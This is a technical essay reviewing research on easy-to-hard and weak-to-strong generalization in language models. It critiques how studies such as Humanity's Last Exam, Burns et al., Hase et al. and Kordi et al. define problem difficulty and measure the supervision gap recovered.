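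The size of the problem varied a lot between datasets. The classifier flagged 15,000 of about 500,000 examples in SNLI but only 31 of 40,000 in WinoGrande, possibly because WinoGrande's makers had checked its labels rigorously. So selecting by model failure doesn't always produce a hard set full of errors, since it can only pick up errors that people left in the dataset.

Swayamdipta and colleagues also ran something close to an easy-to-hard experiment. They trained models on different thirds of WinoGrande and tested them on its evaluation questions, which AFLite had already filtered. Accuracy was 69.4% after training on the easiest third, where the model's probabilities were highest, 73.3% after training on a random third, and 77.9% after training on the hard-to-learn third. Each question has two options, so if we use the 50% expected from guessing as the zero-shot baseline, SGR is 19.4/27.9,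 or about 70%. On a separate set of similar questions not filtered this way, the easy and hard thirds gave 83.9% and 87.2%, for an SGR of 91% by the same calculation. The two test sets differ in more than the filtering, so this is only weak evidence that filtering a test set makes training on easy data look worse.

### Screening questions for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, the set of 2,500 academic questions mentioned earlier, applies the same idea with much stronger models. Before contributors submitted a question, Phan and colleagues tested it on frontier models of 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no images. Every model had to get exact-answer questions wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. They logged over 70,000 attempts to get a question past the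 models. About 13,000 succeeded, and human reviewers chose the final set from those.

The reviewers didn't apply a strict human standard of difficulty. Their instructions said that questions should usually be at graduate level, but an easier one could be acceptable if the model couldn't answer it.

On the finished exam, the models scored as follows on the questions without images.

| Model | Helped to screen the questions | Score |
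| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | yes | 7.8% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the screening models' correct answers to randomness, but the allowance for multiple-choice questions could also account for many of them. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, and if exactly one of six models had answered each of these correctly, the six would average 4% overall.

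Going by Phang and colleagues' results, the four screening models in the table should score lower than equally able models that weren't used for screening. The table can't confirm this because it has no independent measure of ability. Grok 2 wasn't used for screening but still scored lower than three of the four.

### Audits of the answers

The human review wasn't designed to catch the wrong recorded answers that such a screen lets through. Reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The error rate after screening can be high even if contributors are careful. If every question with a wrong recorded answer passed the screen, about 2,000 such questions among the 70,000 attempts (just under 3%) would make up 15% of the 13,000 that went on to review.

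FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

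Phan and colleagues reached lower estimates. They had experts check a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised others with similar faults, and then checked 200 more. They estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions. In response to FutureHouse, they also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, using several reviewers, and found a rate of about 18%. When a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the rate rose to 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's result. They argue that a lone reviewer may not know of a decades-old paper that settles a question, and that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which a literature search is unlikely to confirm. These points are reasonable, but they also mean that outsiders can't easily check some of the answers.

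In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those they tested. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A repaired question didn't necessarily have a wrong recorded answer, because a repair could be to the worked solution alone, which isn't used in scoring.

The change in scores better indicates the damage. The seven models in Zhai and colleagues' results gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the researchers had changed the problem or the answer, and 8 to 12 points on all the questions without images. Dividing the smaller gain by the larger suggests that the repaired questions make up about a quarter of the test.

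All seven models also scored higher on the repaired questions than on the repaired exam as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43% on the repaired questions and 29% overall. That would make sense if many of these questions were never especially hard and passed the screen only because the recorded answer was wrong. But there are other possible explanations. Zhai and colleagues used models to check answers and propose repairs, so the new answers may favor those that models tend to give, even though experts made the final decisions. Some of the 689 uncertain questions in the rest of the exam may also still have wrong answers.

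### Hard for which models, and when

In early 2025, o3-mini had the best score in Phan and colleagues' results for the questions without images, at 13.4%. About a year later, Zhai and colleagues measured 40.4% for Gemini 3 Pro on the original version of the test and 48.2% on the repaired one. Neither luck nor the repairs can explain the 27-point rise on the original questions. Memorisation might explain some of it, since the questions are public. Phan and colleagues keep a private set of questions to check for that.

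The questions hardly changed over that year, and nothing suggests that people found them easier, but a large share stopped being hard if "hard" means that models fail. A model-derived difficulty label therefore needs a date and a list of models. For example, Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that were hard for up to six particular models in 2024.

Screening the exam again with newer models would make it hard again, but it would also repeat the problem. Screening with Gemini 3 Pro would remove about 40% of the original questions and bring that model's score back to near zero, even though its abilities had not changed. It would also raise the share of questions whose recorded answers are wrong. If that share were 15% and the model never gave any of the wrong recorded answers, all of those questions would remain and the share would rise to about 25%.

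Leaving the exam unchanged has one advantage for experiments on newer models. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, wasn't used to filter the questions, which were kept because weaker models got them wrong. The filtering therefore can't have lowered its score by selecting questions that it missed by chance.

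## Hard problems defined by a weaker model's failures

Rating difficulty with a weaker model avoids classing problems as hard just because the evaluated model failed them by chance. The weaker model might also stand in for a person who can't label the problems. Burns and colleagues based their weak-to-strong experiments on that substitution. In an appendix, they also tested easy-to-hard generalization, using chess puzzles rated by people, language tasks rated by models of different sizes, and language tasks ranked by GPT-4.

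### Chess puzzles with human ratings

The hard set contained Lichess puzzles with an Elo above 2000. For the easy training sets, Burns and colleagues capped the Elo at each multiple of 100 from 800 to 1300 and drew 50,000 random puzzles from below each cap (25,000 for the lowest, where there weren't enough). They also trained models on puzzles of every level and, in some comparisons, only on hard ones. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the paper gives their sizes only as fractions of GPT-4's training compute, which span seven orders of magnitude across all its experiments. Each model received the moves leading up to a position and had to produce the next move.

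Averaged over all the test puzzles, models trained on easy puzzles generally beat the zero-shot baseline, even when the training puzzles were capped at an Elo of 800. The benefit often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, but not to the hardest ones. On the hard set, the models did about as well as the baseline or slightly worse, so if training on hard puzzles raised the hard-set score at all, SGR was around zero or slightly negative.

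Selection by model failure can't explain this result, because the ratings come from people's attempts. The strong baseline may partly explain it. Pretraining had included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, so the models perhaps had little to learn from puzzles rated below 800, and training on them may have pushed the models towards obvious captures. The ratings are also imperfect because they apply to a puzzle's whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first, so some puzzles in the hard set may have had an easy first move. But that should have made easy training look better on the hard set.

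### Language tasks rated by a family of models

Most of the language datasets had no human difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues rated each example's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that got it right after training on other examples from the same task. Hase and colleagues classify this rule, described earlier, as model-based.

Because every larger model must be right as well, a single error can change an example's rating. Suppose four models each independently have a 90% chance of getting an example right. All four succeed, giving the example the lowest difficulty rating, only 66% of the time. The largest model gets it wrong 10% of the time, and the example is then rated too hard for all four. Guessing can also make a hard example look easy. These tasks had two possible answers, so an example on which all four models guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being rated as easiest.

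Burns and colleagues then trained models on examples up to various difficulty cut-offs, using the same number of examples each time. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, but for the smaller models it then fell, usually once the cut-off passed the model's own size. Large models trained on easy examples often performed well.

The fall in test accuracy is partly circular. Examples rated above a model's size are, by definition, ones that a model of that size or a larger one got wrong, so unsurprisingly the model struggles to learn them. But the definition doesn't imply that including them lowers test accuracy. Label errors might contribute, since an example with a wrong recorded answer tends to get the highest difficulty rating. They would mostly affect the highest cut-off, though, and the fall began near each model's own size.

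The experiment scored every model on the same full test set, so the rating models' failures didn't lower any model's baseline. But this also means there is no separate score for hard problems, and a good average can hide a failure on them. If a fifth of a test is hard, and easy training raises the score by 10 points on the rest but lowers it by 2 points on the hard part, the overall score rises by 7.6 points. Something like this happened in chess, where the average improved but the hard-set score didn't.

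Both experiments found that training on easy problems can work fairly well, as measured on their full test sets. Only the chess experiment reported a separate score for the hardest problems. The two experiments therefore don't show that human-derived difficulty leads to pessimistic results and model-derived difficulty to optimistic ones. Kordi and colleagues later scored each model-derived difficulty level separately and found only limited easy-to-hard generalization.

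### Asking GPT-4 which question is easier

Burns and colleagues wrote that they ultimately cared about difficulty for humans, not for models of limited capacity. To roughly estimate human difficulty, they showed GPT-4 pairs of questions, asked which was easier, and turned the answers into Elo scores. They then trained models on the easiest 30% or 50% and tested them on harder examples. Easy-to-hard generalization looked very good in these preliminary results.

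Noise in the scores may explain part of that, as they point out. If GPT-4's rankings were random, the "easy" training set would be an ordinary sample of the data, and training on it would work as well as training on the "hard" set. SGR would then be about 1 even without any easy-to-hard generalization.

They also compared GPT-4's scores with human difficulty levels, where a dataset had them, and with a weak model's confidence. The three measures agreed better on reasoning tasks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. They didn't agree much on some language tasks. For example, GPT-4 tended to rank longer questions as harder, but some of those may have been easier for small models because they supplied more context.

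### Can a weak model stand in for a person?

Researchers use a weaker model's failures to define hard problems because they want to know what happens on problems the supervisor can't label. The supervisor in the experiment is a small model, so on this argument the problems it fails are the right hard set by definition. This method also makes experiments quick, since nobody has to recruit people, and researchers can repeat them with any pair of models.

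A hard set built from a weaker model's failures also keeps problems that the supervisor can't label but the evaluated model can solve. Filtering by the evaluated model's own failures removes these problems, which was the earlier objection to it. The weak-to-strong experiments suggest that there are many of them. On tasks with two possible answers, a strong model that disagrees with its supervisor's mistake must be right, so its rate of disagreement on those mistakes is its accuracy on a hard set defined by the supervisor's failures. Burns and colleagues found that this rate rose with the strong model's size, even though they had trained the strong models on the supervisor's labels.

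However, the result applies to human supervisors only if the small model fails on roughly the same problems that people do. The comparison with GPT-4's rankings supports this somewhat in mathematics but not much in language. Burns and colleagues say that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models, and the reverse. They warn that weak models' errors may differ in kind from human errors, and suggest checking whether the results look similar when third-grade children supervise the strongest models. That would be a good test of whether a small model can stand in for human supervisors, but they left it to future work.

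The small model may also fail for reasons that the strong model shares. The models in the GPT-4 family shared their pretraining data, so a misconception common in that data could affect models of every size. Agreement between supervisor and student was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. On a task with two answers, this means more than half of the student's errors were on examples the supervisor also got wrong. But imitation of the supervisor's labels, shared misconceptions and the difficulty of the examples could each produce that pattern, so it doesn't show how many of the shared errors came from the pretraining data. A cleaner test would be to train the strong model on correct labels, then compare its errors with those of small models pretrained on the same data and on different data.

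*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines why models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and reports that training them to follow instructions strengthens this trend. A rating model much weaker than the evaluated model may therefore share fewer of its errors than one that is only slightly weaker.

The most serious objection is that an experiment with a small model as the supervisor could miss a failure that may occur with human supervisors. If people label every easy problem correctly, "give the true answer" and "give the answer a person would give" fit the training data equally well. The two rules often give different answers on hard problems, because people often get those wrong. A strong model pretrained on human writing may be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn the second rule. Today's strong models have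 had much less practice at predicting the answers of a particular small model, so they may be less likely to learn to imitate one.

Burns and colleagues raised this worry about training on imperfect labels and simulated an extreme case by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak model's answer. This made the supervisor trivially easy to imitate. The performance gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With an extra training term that rewards confident predictions, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. Correct labels on easy problems would remove the supervisor's mistakes from the training data, but the model could still learn either of the two rules.

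### Patterns that a weak model can't use

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, define difficulty formally by what a weak model can't use. They treat each example as a pair of features, (x_easy, x_hard), and assume that the weak model ignores the second: its answer to (x_easy, x_hard) is the same as its answer to (x_easy, 0). Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, give the example of recognising a dog, where the face might be an easy pattern and the tail a hard one. There are then three kinds of photo:

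- easy-only, with a face but no tail;
- hard-only, with a tail but no face;
- overlapping, with both.

The weak model labels an overlapping photo correctly because of the face. A stronger model trained on that label can learn that the tail also indicates a dog, and then recognise photos that show only a tail. Oh and colleagues prove that, for the simple networks they analyse, any weak model gets exactly half of the hard-only examples right, the same as guessing, while some strong model gets every example right. The definition of "hard" therefore guarantees that the weak model fails, but whether the strong model succeeds depends on its training.

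This suggests why easy-to-hard results might differ between datasets. Correct labels on easy-only photos contain no information about tails, so training on them should give an SGR of about 0. Overlapping photos could give a much higher SGR, even though the weak model would label both kinds equally well. Shin and colleagues found the same contrast in artificial data labeled by the weak model. Adding overlapping examples raised accuracy on hard-only examples, but adding easy-only examples didn't. Adding hard-only examples didn't help either, because their labels were close to random.

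Real data don't come divided into easy and hard features, so Shin and colleagues estimate the groups.

1. Record the weak model's confidence in its answer to each example, sort the examples by confidence, and find the point where the scores shift most clearly. Examples below it count as hard-only.
2. Compare each remaining example with the hard-only ones, using the internal activations of a neural network. Examples that closely resemble a hard-only one count as overlapping, and the rest as easy-only. Another shift in the sorted scores sets the boundary.

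Neither step uses the recorded answers, so a wrong answer in the key can't put an example in the hard-only group. But that group won't include problems that the weak model gets wrong with high confidence, and a supervisor is least likely to notice errors of that kind.

With Qwen1.5 0.5B as the weak model, the procedure classed 8% of a set of Amazon reviews and 59% of HellaSwag as hard-only. HellaSwag asks for a sensible continuation of a description of an everyday scene, which most people would find easy. Its large hard-only group reflects the limits of a model with half a billion parameters more than the limits of what people can label.

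The groups depend on the weak model's confidence and on whichever network supplies the activations, so they could also depend on the evaluated model. Shin and colleagues tested this on datasets labelled by combining several crude sources. They used a small neural network to find the overlapping examples, then trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on them. The trend was similar, which suggests that the groups partly reflect the data, not just one model. They didn't report the same check for language models.

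In the main language experiments, Llama 3 8B learned from the Qwen model's labels on 19 datasets. Its accuracy generally rose with the share of overlapping examples in its training data, and on some datasets it came close to the accuracy reached by training on correct labels. But the overlapping examples replaced others that included the hard-only ones, where the weak model's labels are least reliable, so some of the improvement may have come from cleaner labels. The scores also cover whole test sets, so they don't show how much of the gain was on hard problems.

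Cleaner labels don't always help, though. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when label accuracy was around 60%, but stopped helping once it reached 70% to 80%. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that filtering for better labels lowers the quality of the remaining questions, which may harm generalization to hard questions. In Shin and colleagues' terms, a strict filter might be discarding overlapping examples along with the mislabelled ones.

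## One study with six human measures and one model measure

If selecting hard problems by model failure distorts an experiment, selecting them by people's ratings should change the result. Hase and colleagues tried both kinds of difficulty on the same datasets, with the same models and training methods. They released the study in January 2024 and published the final version that August at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Most of their figures are for Llama-2-70b, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. They concluded that easy training data are usually 70% to 100% as good as hard training data. Kordi and colleagues later disputed this, using ratings from thousands of models.

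### Four datasets and their cut-offs

ARC's science questions come with a school grade from 3 to 8, an expert's difficulty rating from 1 to 3, and a rating from 1 to 5 for the kind of thinking required, where 1 means remembering and 5 means evaluating. Hase and colleagues took 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions from MMLU, covering mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. StrategyQA has 2,290 yes/no trivia questions, and its difficulty measure is the number of separate facts needed for the answer. GSM8K's measure is the number of steps in a human-written solution.

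In the main experiment, Llama-2-70b's prompt contained ten solved examples, or eight for StrategyQA and GSM8K, where the examples also included the reasoning. The table gives the resulting SGR on each hard set.

| Dataset and measure | Easy | Hard | SGR | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC, school grade | 3–5 | 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| ARC, expert difficulty | 1 | 3 | 0.98 ± 0.36 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
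| ARC, kind of thinking | 1–2 | 4–5 | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| MMLU, level | high school | college | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
| StrategyQA, facts | 1–2 | 4–5 | 0.72 ± 0.93 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
| GSM8K, steps | 2–3 | 6–11 | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

To get the intervals, they ran each experiment with five random draws of training examples, then resampled both the test questions and the draws 100,000 times.

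### What the intervals do to the headline

The range of 70% to 100% covers the six estimates but not their uncertainty. Only two intervals, for school grade and kind of thinking on ARC, lie entirely above 70%. The StrategyQA interval includes both 0%, where easy examples are useless, and 100%, where they are as good as hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested only whether SGR differs from 0%. They describe the results as statistically significant, but the StrategyQA result is not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.079).

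The intervals are wide because SGR divides by a small gain. On the college questions, Llama-2-70b scored 48.3% with no examples, 53.5% with easy examples and 53.6% with hard ones. The gain from hard examples is about 32 of 603 questions, so six more correct answers with easy examples would raise SGR by almost 0.2.

The six results also cover only four of the six human measures. The other two are the number of words in the question and the number of characters in the answer, with cut-offs at the 30th and 70th percentiles. Calculated from the accuracies that Hase and colleagues report, SGR for answer length is 0.71 on ARC and 0.72 on MMLU. For question length it is 0.67 on ARC, 0.69 on MMLU and 0.43 on StrategyQA, all below the headline range. Length is a doubtful measure of difficulty, though, since long examples may help with long questions just because the two look alike.

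SGR also depended on the training method. On StrategyQA, Hase and colleagues got an SGR of 0.61 with a linear classifier and 0.69 with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. On GSM8K, QLoRA gave only 0.5, and they couldn't use the classifier because the problems have no answer choices.

For school science questions whose difficulty is rated by grade or kind of thinking, there is strong evidence that training on easy examples works nearly as well as training on hard ones. The estimates for college questions and multi-step problems are encouraging but could be far off.

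### Counted steps on GSM8K and StrategyQA

On GSM8K problems with six or more steps, Llama-2-70b solved 23.7% after easy examples and 28.2% after hard ones. On problems of all lengths, easy examples did slightly better, 45.8% against 45.4%, because they helped more with the shorter problems. Hase and colleagues offer the full-test result as a reason for optimism about GSM8K, but that average doesn't show the 4.5-point shortfall on the long problems. Similarly, the average in the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues didn't show the lack of improvement on the hardest puzzles.

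GSM8K's low zero-shot baseline probably also makes easy training look better than it is. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of all the problems with no examples and 56% with eight randomly chosen ones. Eight examples can show a model how to lay out the steps and end with an answer that the scoring program will find, but they are unlikely to teach it arithmetic. Easy examples show the format as well as hard ones do. If a better prompt had raised the zero-shot score on the long problems to 15%, SGR would be (23.7 − 15)/(28.2 − 15), or 66%.

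StrategyQA has a more reasonable baseline. On questions that need four or five facts, the model scored 60.9% with no examples, 66.2% with easy ones and 68.3% with hard ones. It answered about nine fewer of the 427 questions correctly after training on easy examples than after training on hard ones.

Easy examples could still be better value for money even if each is slightly less useful. Hase and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10 to 320 examples and assumed that a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one. For the same money, easy data gave higher accuracy on the hard set in three of five comparisons. In the other two (kind of thinking on ARC and number of facts on StrategyQA), hard data eventually matched or beat easy data. In a separate test on MMLU, easy data with 10% wrong labels did better than hard data with 20%.

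### How four small models rate a question

The model measure, minimum description length, comes from the theory of data compression. When someone sends the answers to a list of questions the recipient already has, a model that predicts the answers well makes the message shorter. If the model trains on the answers sent so far, its predictions improve and each later answer takes less space. The total length of the message reflects how hard the answers are to learn.

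Hase and colleagues adapted this idea to rate single questions. They averaged each small model's confidence in the correct answer over the five training sizes, from 5 to 900 examples, and then averaged the results over the four models. If a model's confidence in the correct answer rises through 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 as the training set grows, the average is 0.6. A question on which it stays at 0.25, as if the model were guessing among four options, is much harder by this measure.

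The rating models were Falcon-7b, Mistral-7b, Persimmon-8b and Llama-1-7b. A quarter of each rating comes from Llama-1-7b, a predecessor of the main evaluated model, Llama-2-70b.

The full procedure uses up 1,000 questions, 900 for training and 100 for validation. ARC has enough to spare, but MMLU and StrategyQA don't. For those two datasets, the four rating models answered without this training, so the measure is just how confident they were in the right answer.

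Hase and colleagues dropped the measure for GSM8K because the rating models did so badly on it. If every model gives almost every correct answer a tiny probability, the ratings can't reliably separate a two-step problem from an eight-step one. The measure is meant to simulate people facing problems beyond their ability, but it fails when the problems are furthest beyond the rating models' ability. Counting steps still works on these problems because somebody has already written out a solution.

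### Results with the model measure

The hard set for the model measure was also the hardest 30% of questions. The table compares the model measure with the human measures, using the scores Hase and colleagues report for Llama-2-70b. The SGR values here are recalculated from rounded scores, so they can differ by 0.01 from those in the earlier table.

| Hard set | No examples | Easy examples | Hard examples | SGR |
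| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC, eighth grade | 83.1% | 89.7% | 89.9% | 0.97 |
| ARC, untrained raters | 71.9% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 0.81 |
| ARC, raters trained as linear classifiers | 68.9% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 0.79 |
| ARC, raters trained with QLoRA | 65.9% | 77.1% | 79.2% | 0.84 |
| MMLU, college | 48.3% | 53.5% | 53.6% | 0.98 |
| MMLU, untrained raters | 37.4% | 48.1% | 46.6% | 1.16 |
| StrategyQA, 4–5 facts | 60.9% | 66.2% | 68.3% | 0.72 |
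| StrategyQA, untrained raters | 26.9% | 66.6% | 83.6% | 0.70 |

On the ARC questions that are hardest for small models, Llama-2-70b scores 66% to 72% zero-shot, compared with 83% on eighth-grade questions and 86% on the whole dataset. The choice of cut-offs partly explains the gap, since the model measure selects only the hardest 30% of questions, while eighth-grade questions make up 45% of the dataset. But Llama-2-70b still scores 82.7% on the hardest 30% by question length. Other models rated the questions and Llama-2-70b was tested separately, so chance errors in the ratings don't explain its low scores either. The rest of the gap comes from difficulty that all the models share, along with any shared misconceptions and label errors.

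SGR on ARC is 0.79 to 0.84 with the model measure and 0.96 to 1.00 with grade, expert difficulty and kind of thinking. Without intervals for the model measure, it's unclear how much of that gap is real. If it is real, easy training on ARC looks somewhat less effective with model-derived difficulty, though still clearly useful, and less effective again with the two length measures.

The result on MMLU was the opposite. On the questions that were hard for the small models, easy examples beat hard ones by 1.5 points, or about 8 of roughly 520 questions. This difference could easily be noise. It could also come from label errors among the hard examples, which would lower the hard-to-hard ceiling and raise SGR.

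The StrategyQA result is the strangest. Guessing between the two possible answers gives about 50%, yet Llama-2-70b scored 26.9% with no examples, so it must have favoured the wrong answer on most of these questions, as the small models had. After hard examples, it scored 83.6%. These questions can't be unusually hard in any ordinary sense, because it scored only 72% to 74% on the full StrategyQA test after easy or hard examples chosen by number of facts.

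A shared preference for one answer would explain both scores. Untrained models often prefer one answer regardless of the question. If all four raters preferred "no", they would give low probabilities to correct answers of "yes", and the hard set would consist mostly of questions whose answer is "yes". A larger model with the same preference would do worse than guessing on that set. After seeing several hard examples, nearly all with the answer "yes", it might switch to preferring "yes" and score well without knowing any more trivia. Hase and colleagues saw a similar problem with answer length, which they didn't use on StrategyQA because it would have separated the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. If this explanation is right, the SGR of 0.70 here mostly measures how examples change a model's preference for "yes" or "no". It is almost the same as the 0.72 for counted facts but probably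 has a different cause.

### Third-grade questions and college questions

High school and college are close together, so Hase and colleagues also tried larger gaps by prompting models with ARC questions and testing them on MMLU's college questions. With Llama-2-70b, SGR was 74% for eighth-grade examples and 57% for third-grade ones. They concluded that generalization may begin to decline when the gap is large enough.

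The decline is small in absolute terms. Llama-2-70b scored 52.2% after eighth-grade examples and 51.3% after third-grade ones, a difference of about five questions out of 603. The ARC examples also come from a different dataset, which may account for part of the drop from high-school examples. The drop was less steep for the chat version of Llama-2-70b and for Qwen-72b, where third-grade examples recovered more than 80% of the gain from college examples.

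In *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, a summary for the Allen Institute for AI, Hase (2024) wrote that scores on college questions were almost as good after third-grade examples as after college ones. Mixtral-8x7B scored 52.8% after third-grade examples and 55.2% after college ones. But it already scored 48.6% with no examples, so third-grade examples gave only 64% of the improvement that college examples did, a measure called the supervision gap recovered (SGR).

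Hase also expected easy examples to remain about as good as hard ones as models improve. This expectation was based on three sizes of Llama-2, for which SGR on the college questions was 109%, 75% and 97%. These numbers show no trend, but one would have been very hard to detect because the differences behind them can be small. For the middle model, hard examples raised the score by just 1.6 points, so its 75% depends on a difference of about two questions.

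### Why ten easy examples might be enough

Hase and colleagues think that easy examples elicit knowledge a model already has. They suggest that a model may represent internally whether a statement is true, and that a few correct answers may prompt it to answer according to that representation. If so, the difficulty of the examples wouldn't matter much. This would also fit the ARC results. Where Llama-2-70b lacks the knowledge to answer a question, no examples will help, so its scores are lower with both easy and hard training while SGR stays fairly high.

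Another possible explanation is that the examples mainly teach the format. To test this, Hase and colleagues used ChatGPT to write trivial questions in the same format as the real ones, such as whether the sky is green when it's sunny. On the college questions, Llama-2-70b scored 48.8% with no examples, 52.7% with trivial ones, 54.0% with high-school ones and 53.6% with college ones. Mixtral-8x7B scored 48.6%, 53.0%, 56.6% and 55.9% in the same four conditions.

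They concluded that format explains only part of the gain, because real questions worked better than trivial ones. That seems right, but trivial questions recovered 81% of the gain from college questions for Llama-2-70b and 60% for Mixtral-8x7B. An SGR of 0.8 can therefore arise when the examples contain almost no science. If the score after trivial examples is the baseline, high-school examples recover all of the remaining gain from college examples, but that gain is only one to three points.

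### Memorised answers and known answers

Hase and colleagues couldn't check whether the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. If a model has memorised the answers, easy examples may elicit them as well as hard ones do. StrategyQA appears to have been in Qwen-72b's training data. On questions that need four or five facts, the model's score rose from 55.7% with no examples to 85.1% with easy ones and 84.9% with hard ones. Recall probably explains why SGR is just over 1, a value that would otherwise indicate perfect easy-to-hard generalization.

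*Paper review: The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training*, written for AI Safety Camp, cites an estimate that about 29% of the questions in ARC and MMLU appear in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, usually with their answers. The source of that estimate found that this overlap raised accuracy considerably on ARC but had little effect on MMLU. The intervals for SGR are also narrowest on ARC, so the most precise results here may be the most affected by memorisation.

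Unlike school grade, model-derived difficulty can keep memorised questions out of the hard set. If the small models have memorised an answer, they give it a high probability, so the question isn't classed as hard. But larger models tend to memorise more, so this filter would miss answers that only Llama-2-70b had memorised.

The other caveat, which applies to every measure in the study, is that people have reliably labelled all the hard questions. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort could label, such as unsolved scientific problems. They note that they couldn't have labelled all the datasets themselves, so the questions are hard for some people but not for the specialists who wrote the answers.

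### Agreement between measures that barely correlate

On ARC, the model measure had a rank correlation of at most 0.14 with any human measure. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution with that correlation, about 36% of the questions in the hardest 30% by the human measure would also be in the hardest 30% by the model measure, compared with 30% if the two were unrelated. The human measures don't agree well with one another either. School grade and expert difficulty have a correlation close to 0, because exam writers include easy and hard questions for every grade.

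Even so, SGR is fairly high with both kinds of measure. The school-grade results can't come from selecting on model failure, because nobody used a model to assign the grades. The ARC results with the model measure show that a hard set built from small models' failures can still respond well to easy training, even though selecting by failure lowered the zero-shot baseline by 11 to 17 points relative to eighth-grade questions.

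But two measures can agree without either having found the questions people can't label. The correlation between them is only 0.14, so the two results are about largely different questions. The results could also agree because of noise, since a measure that is mostly noise pushes SGR towards 1. Burns and colleagues had the same worry about GPT-4's rankings. School grade contains some information about difficulty for models, but not much. With no examples, Llama-2-70b scored 88.9% on questions from grades 3 to 5, only 6 points higher than on eighth-grade questions.

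None of the seven measures directly records whether a person could have labelled the question correctly. If that property is as weakly related to these measures as they are to one another, SGR could be much lower than 70% on questions that people can't label, without contradicting any of these results.

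## Difficulty computed from thousands of language models

Hase and colleagues used four small models to rate the difficulty of questions. Kordi and colleagues used the answers of more than 4,000 models for each dataset and reached a less hopeful conclusion about easy-to-hard generalization. They released the study in November 2025 and published it at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. With so many models, chance has almost no effect on the difficulty scores, so any remaining problems must come from what the models share or from the design of the experiment.

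### From leaderboard answers to ten bins

The researchers fitted a Rasch model to answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard and sorted each dataset into ten equal difficulty bins, numbered here from 0 (easiest) to 9 (hardest).

| Dataset | Content | Questions | Rating models | Questions per bin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC | school science | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 |
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 5,870 | 132 |
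| MATH | competition mathematics | 1,324 | 4,437 | 132 |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in many subjects | 12,032 | 4,359 | 1,203 |
| BBH | reasoning tasks chosen because models find them hard | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 756 | 4,433 | 76 |

They then trained seven instruction-tuned models, four from the Qwen2.5 family (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and three from the Llama 3 family (1 to 8 billion). Each training run used one bin and adjusted all of the model's weights. They scored the trained model on the other nine bins and subtracted the original model's score on each.

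Kordi and colleagues also tried more complicated formulas than the Rasch model. The most complicated one estimates how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones, how easy it is to guess, and how often even the best models miss it. It put questions that no model could answer near the middle of the scale, in bins 4 and 5. They considered this a mistake and kept the Rasch model, which puts such questions at the hard end. That is sensible if "hard" means that models fail, but it also collects mislabeled questions in the hardest bin.

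The Rasch model also has no parameter for guessing, which matters for multiple-choice questions. If every model guessed at random on an ARC question with four options, about 25% would get it right. If 80% of the models chose the same wrong option, at most 20% would get it right, and the question would rank as harder. So questions that lead many models to the same wrong answer are more likely to be in the hardest bin than questions on which models simply guess.

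### Gains near the training bin

Training usually helped most on bins close to the training bin. As the distance grew, the gain shrank, and Kordi and colleagues report that accuracy eventually fell below the zero-shot baseline in both directions. Their main results are for Qwen2.5 14B Instruct:

- On MMLU-Pro, training on bin 0 worked well for the neighbouring easy bins, but performance deteriorated quickly from bin 5 upwards.
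- On BBH, training on the hardest bins made the model worse on easy questions.
- On GSM8K, the gains carried over moderately well between bins. The other Qwen models behaved similarly, but the Llama models gained nothing on most bins.
- On ARC, the gains were close to zero for every combination of training and test bin.

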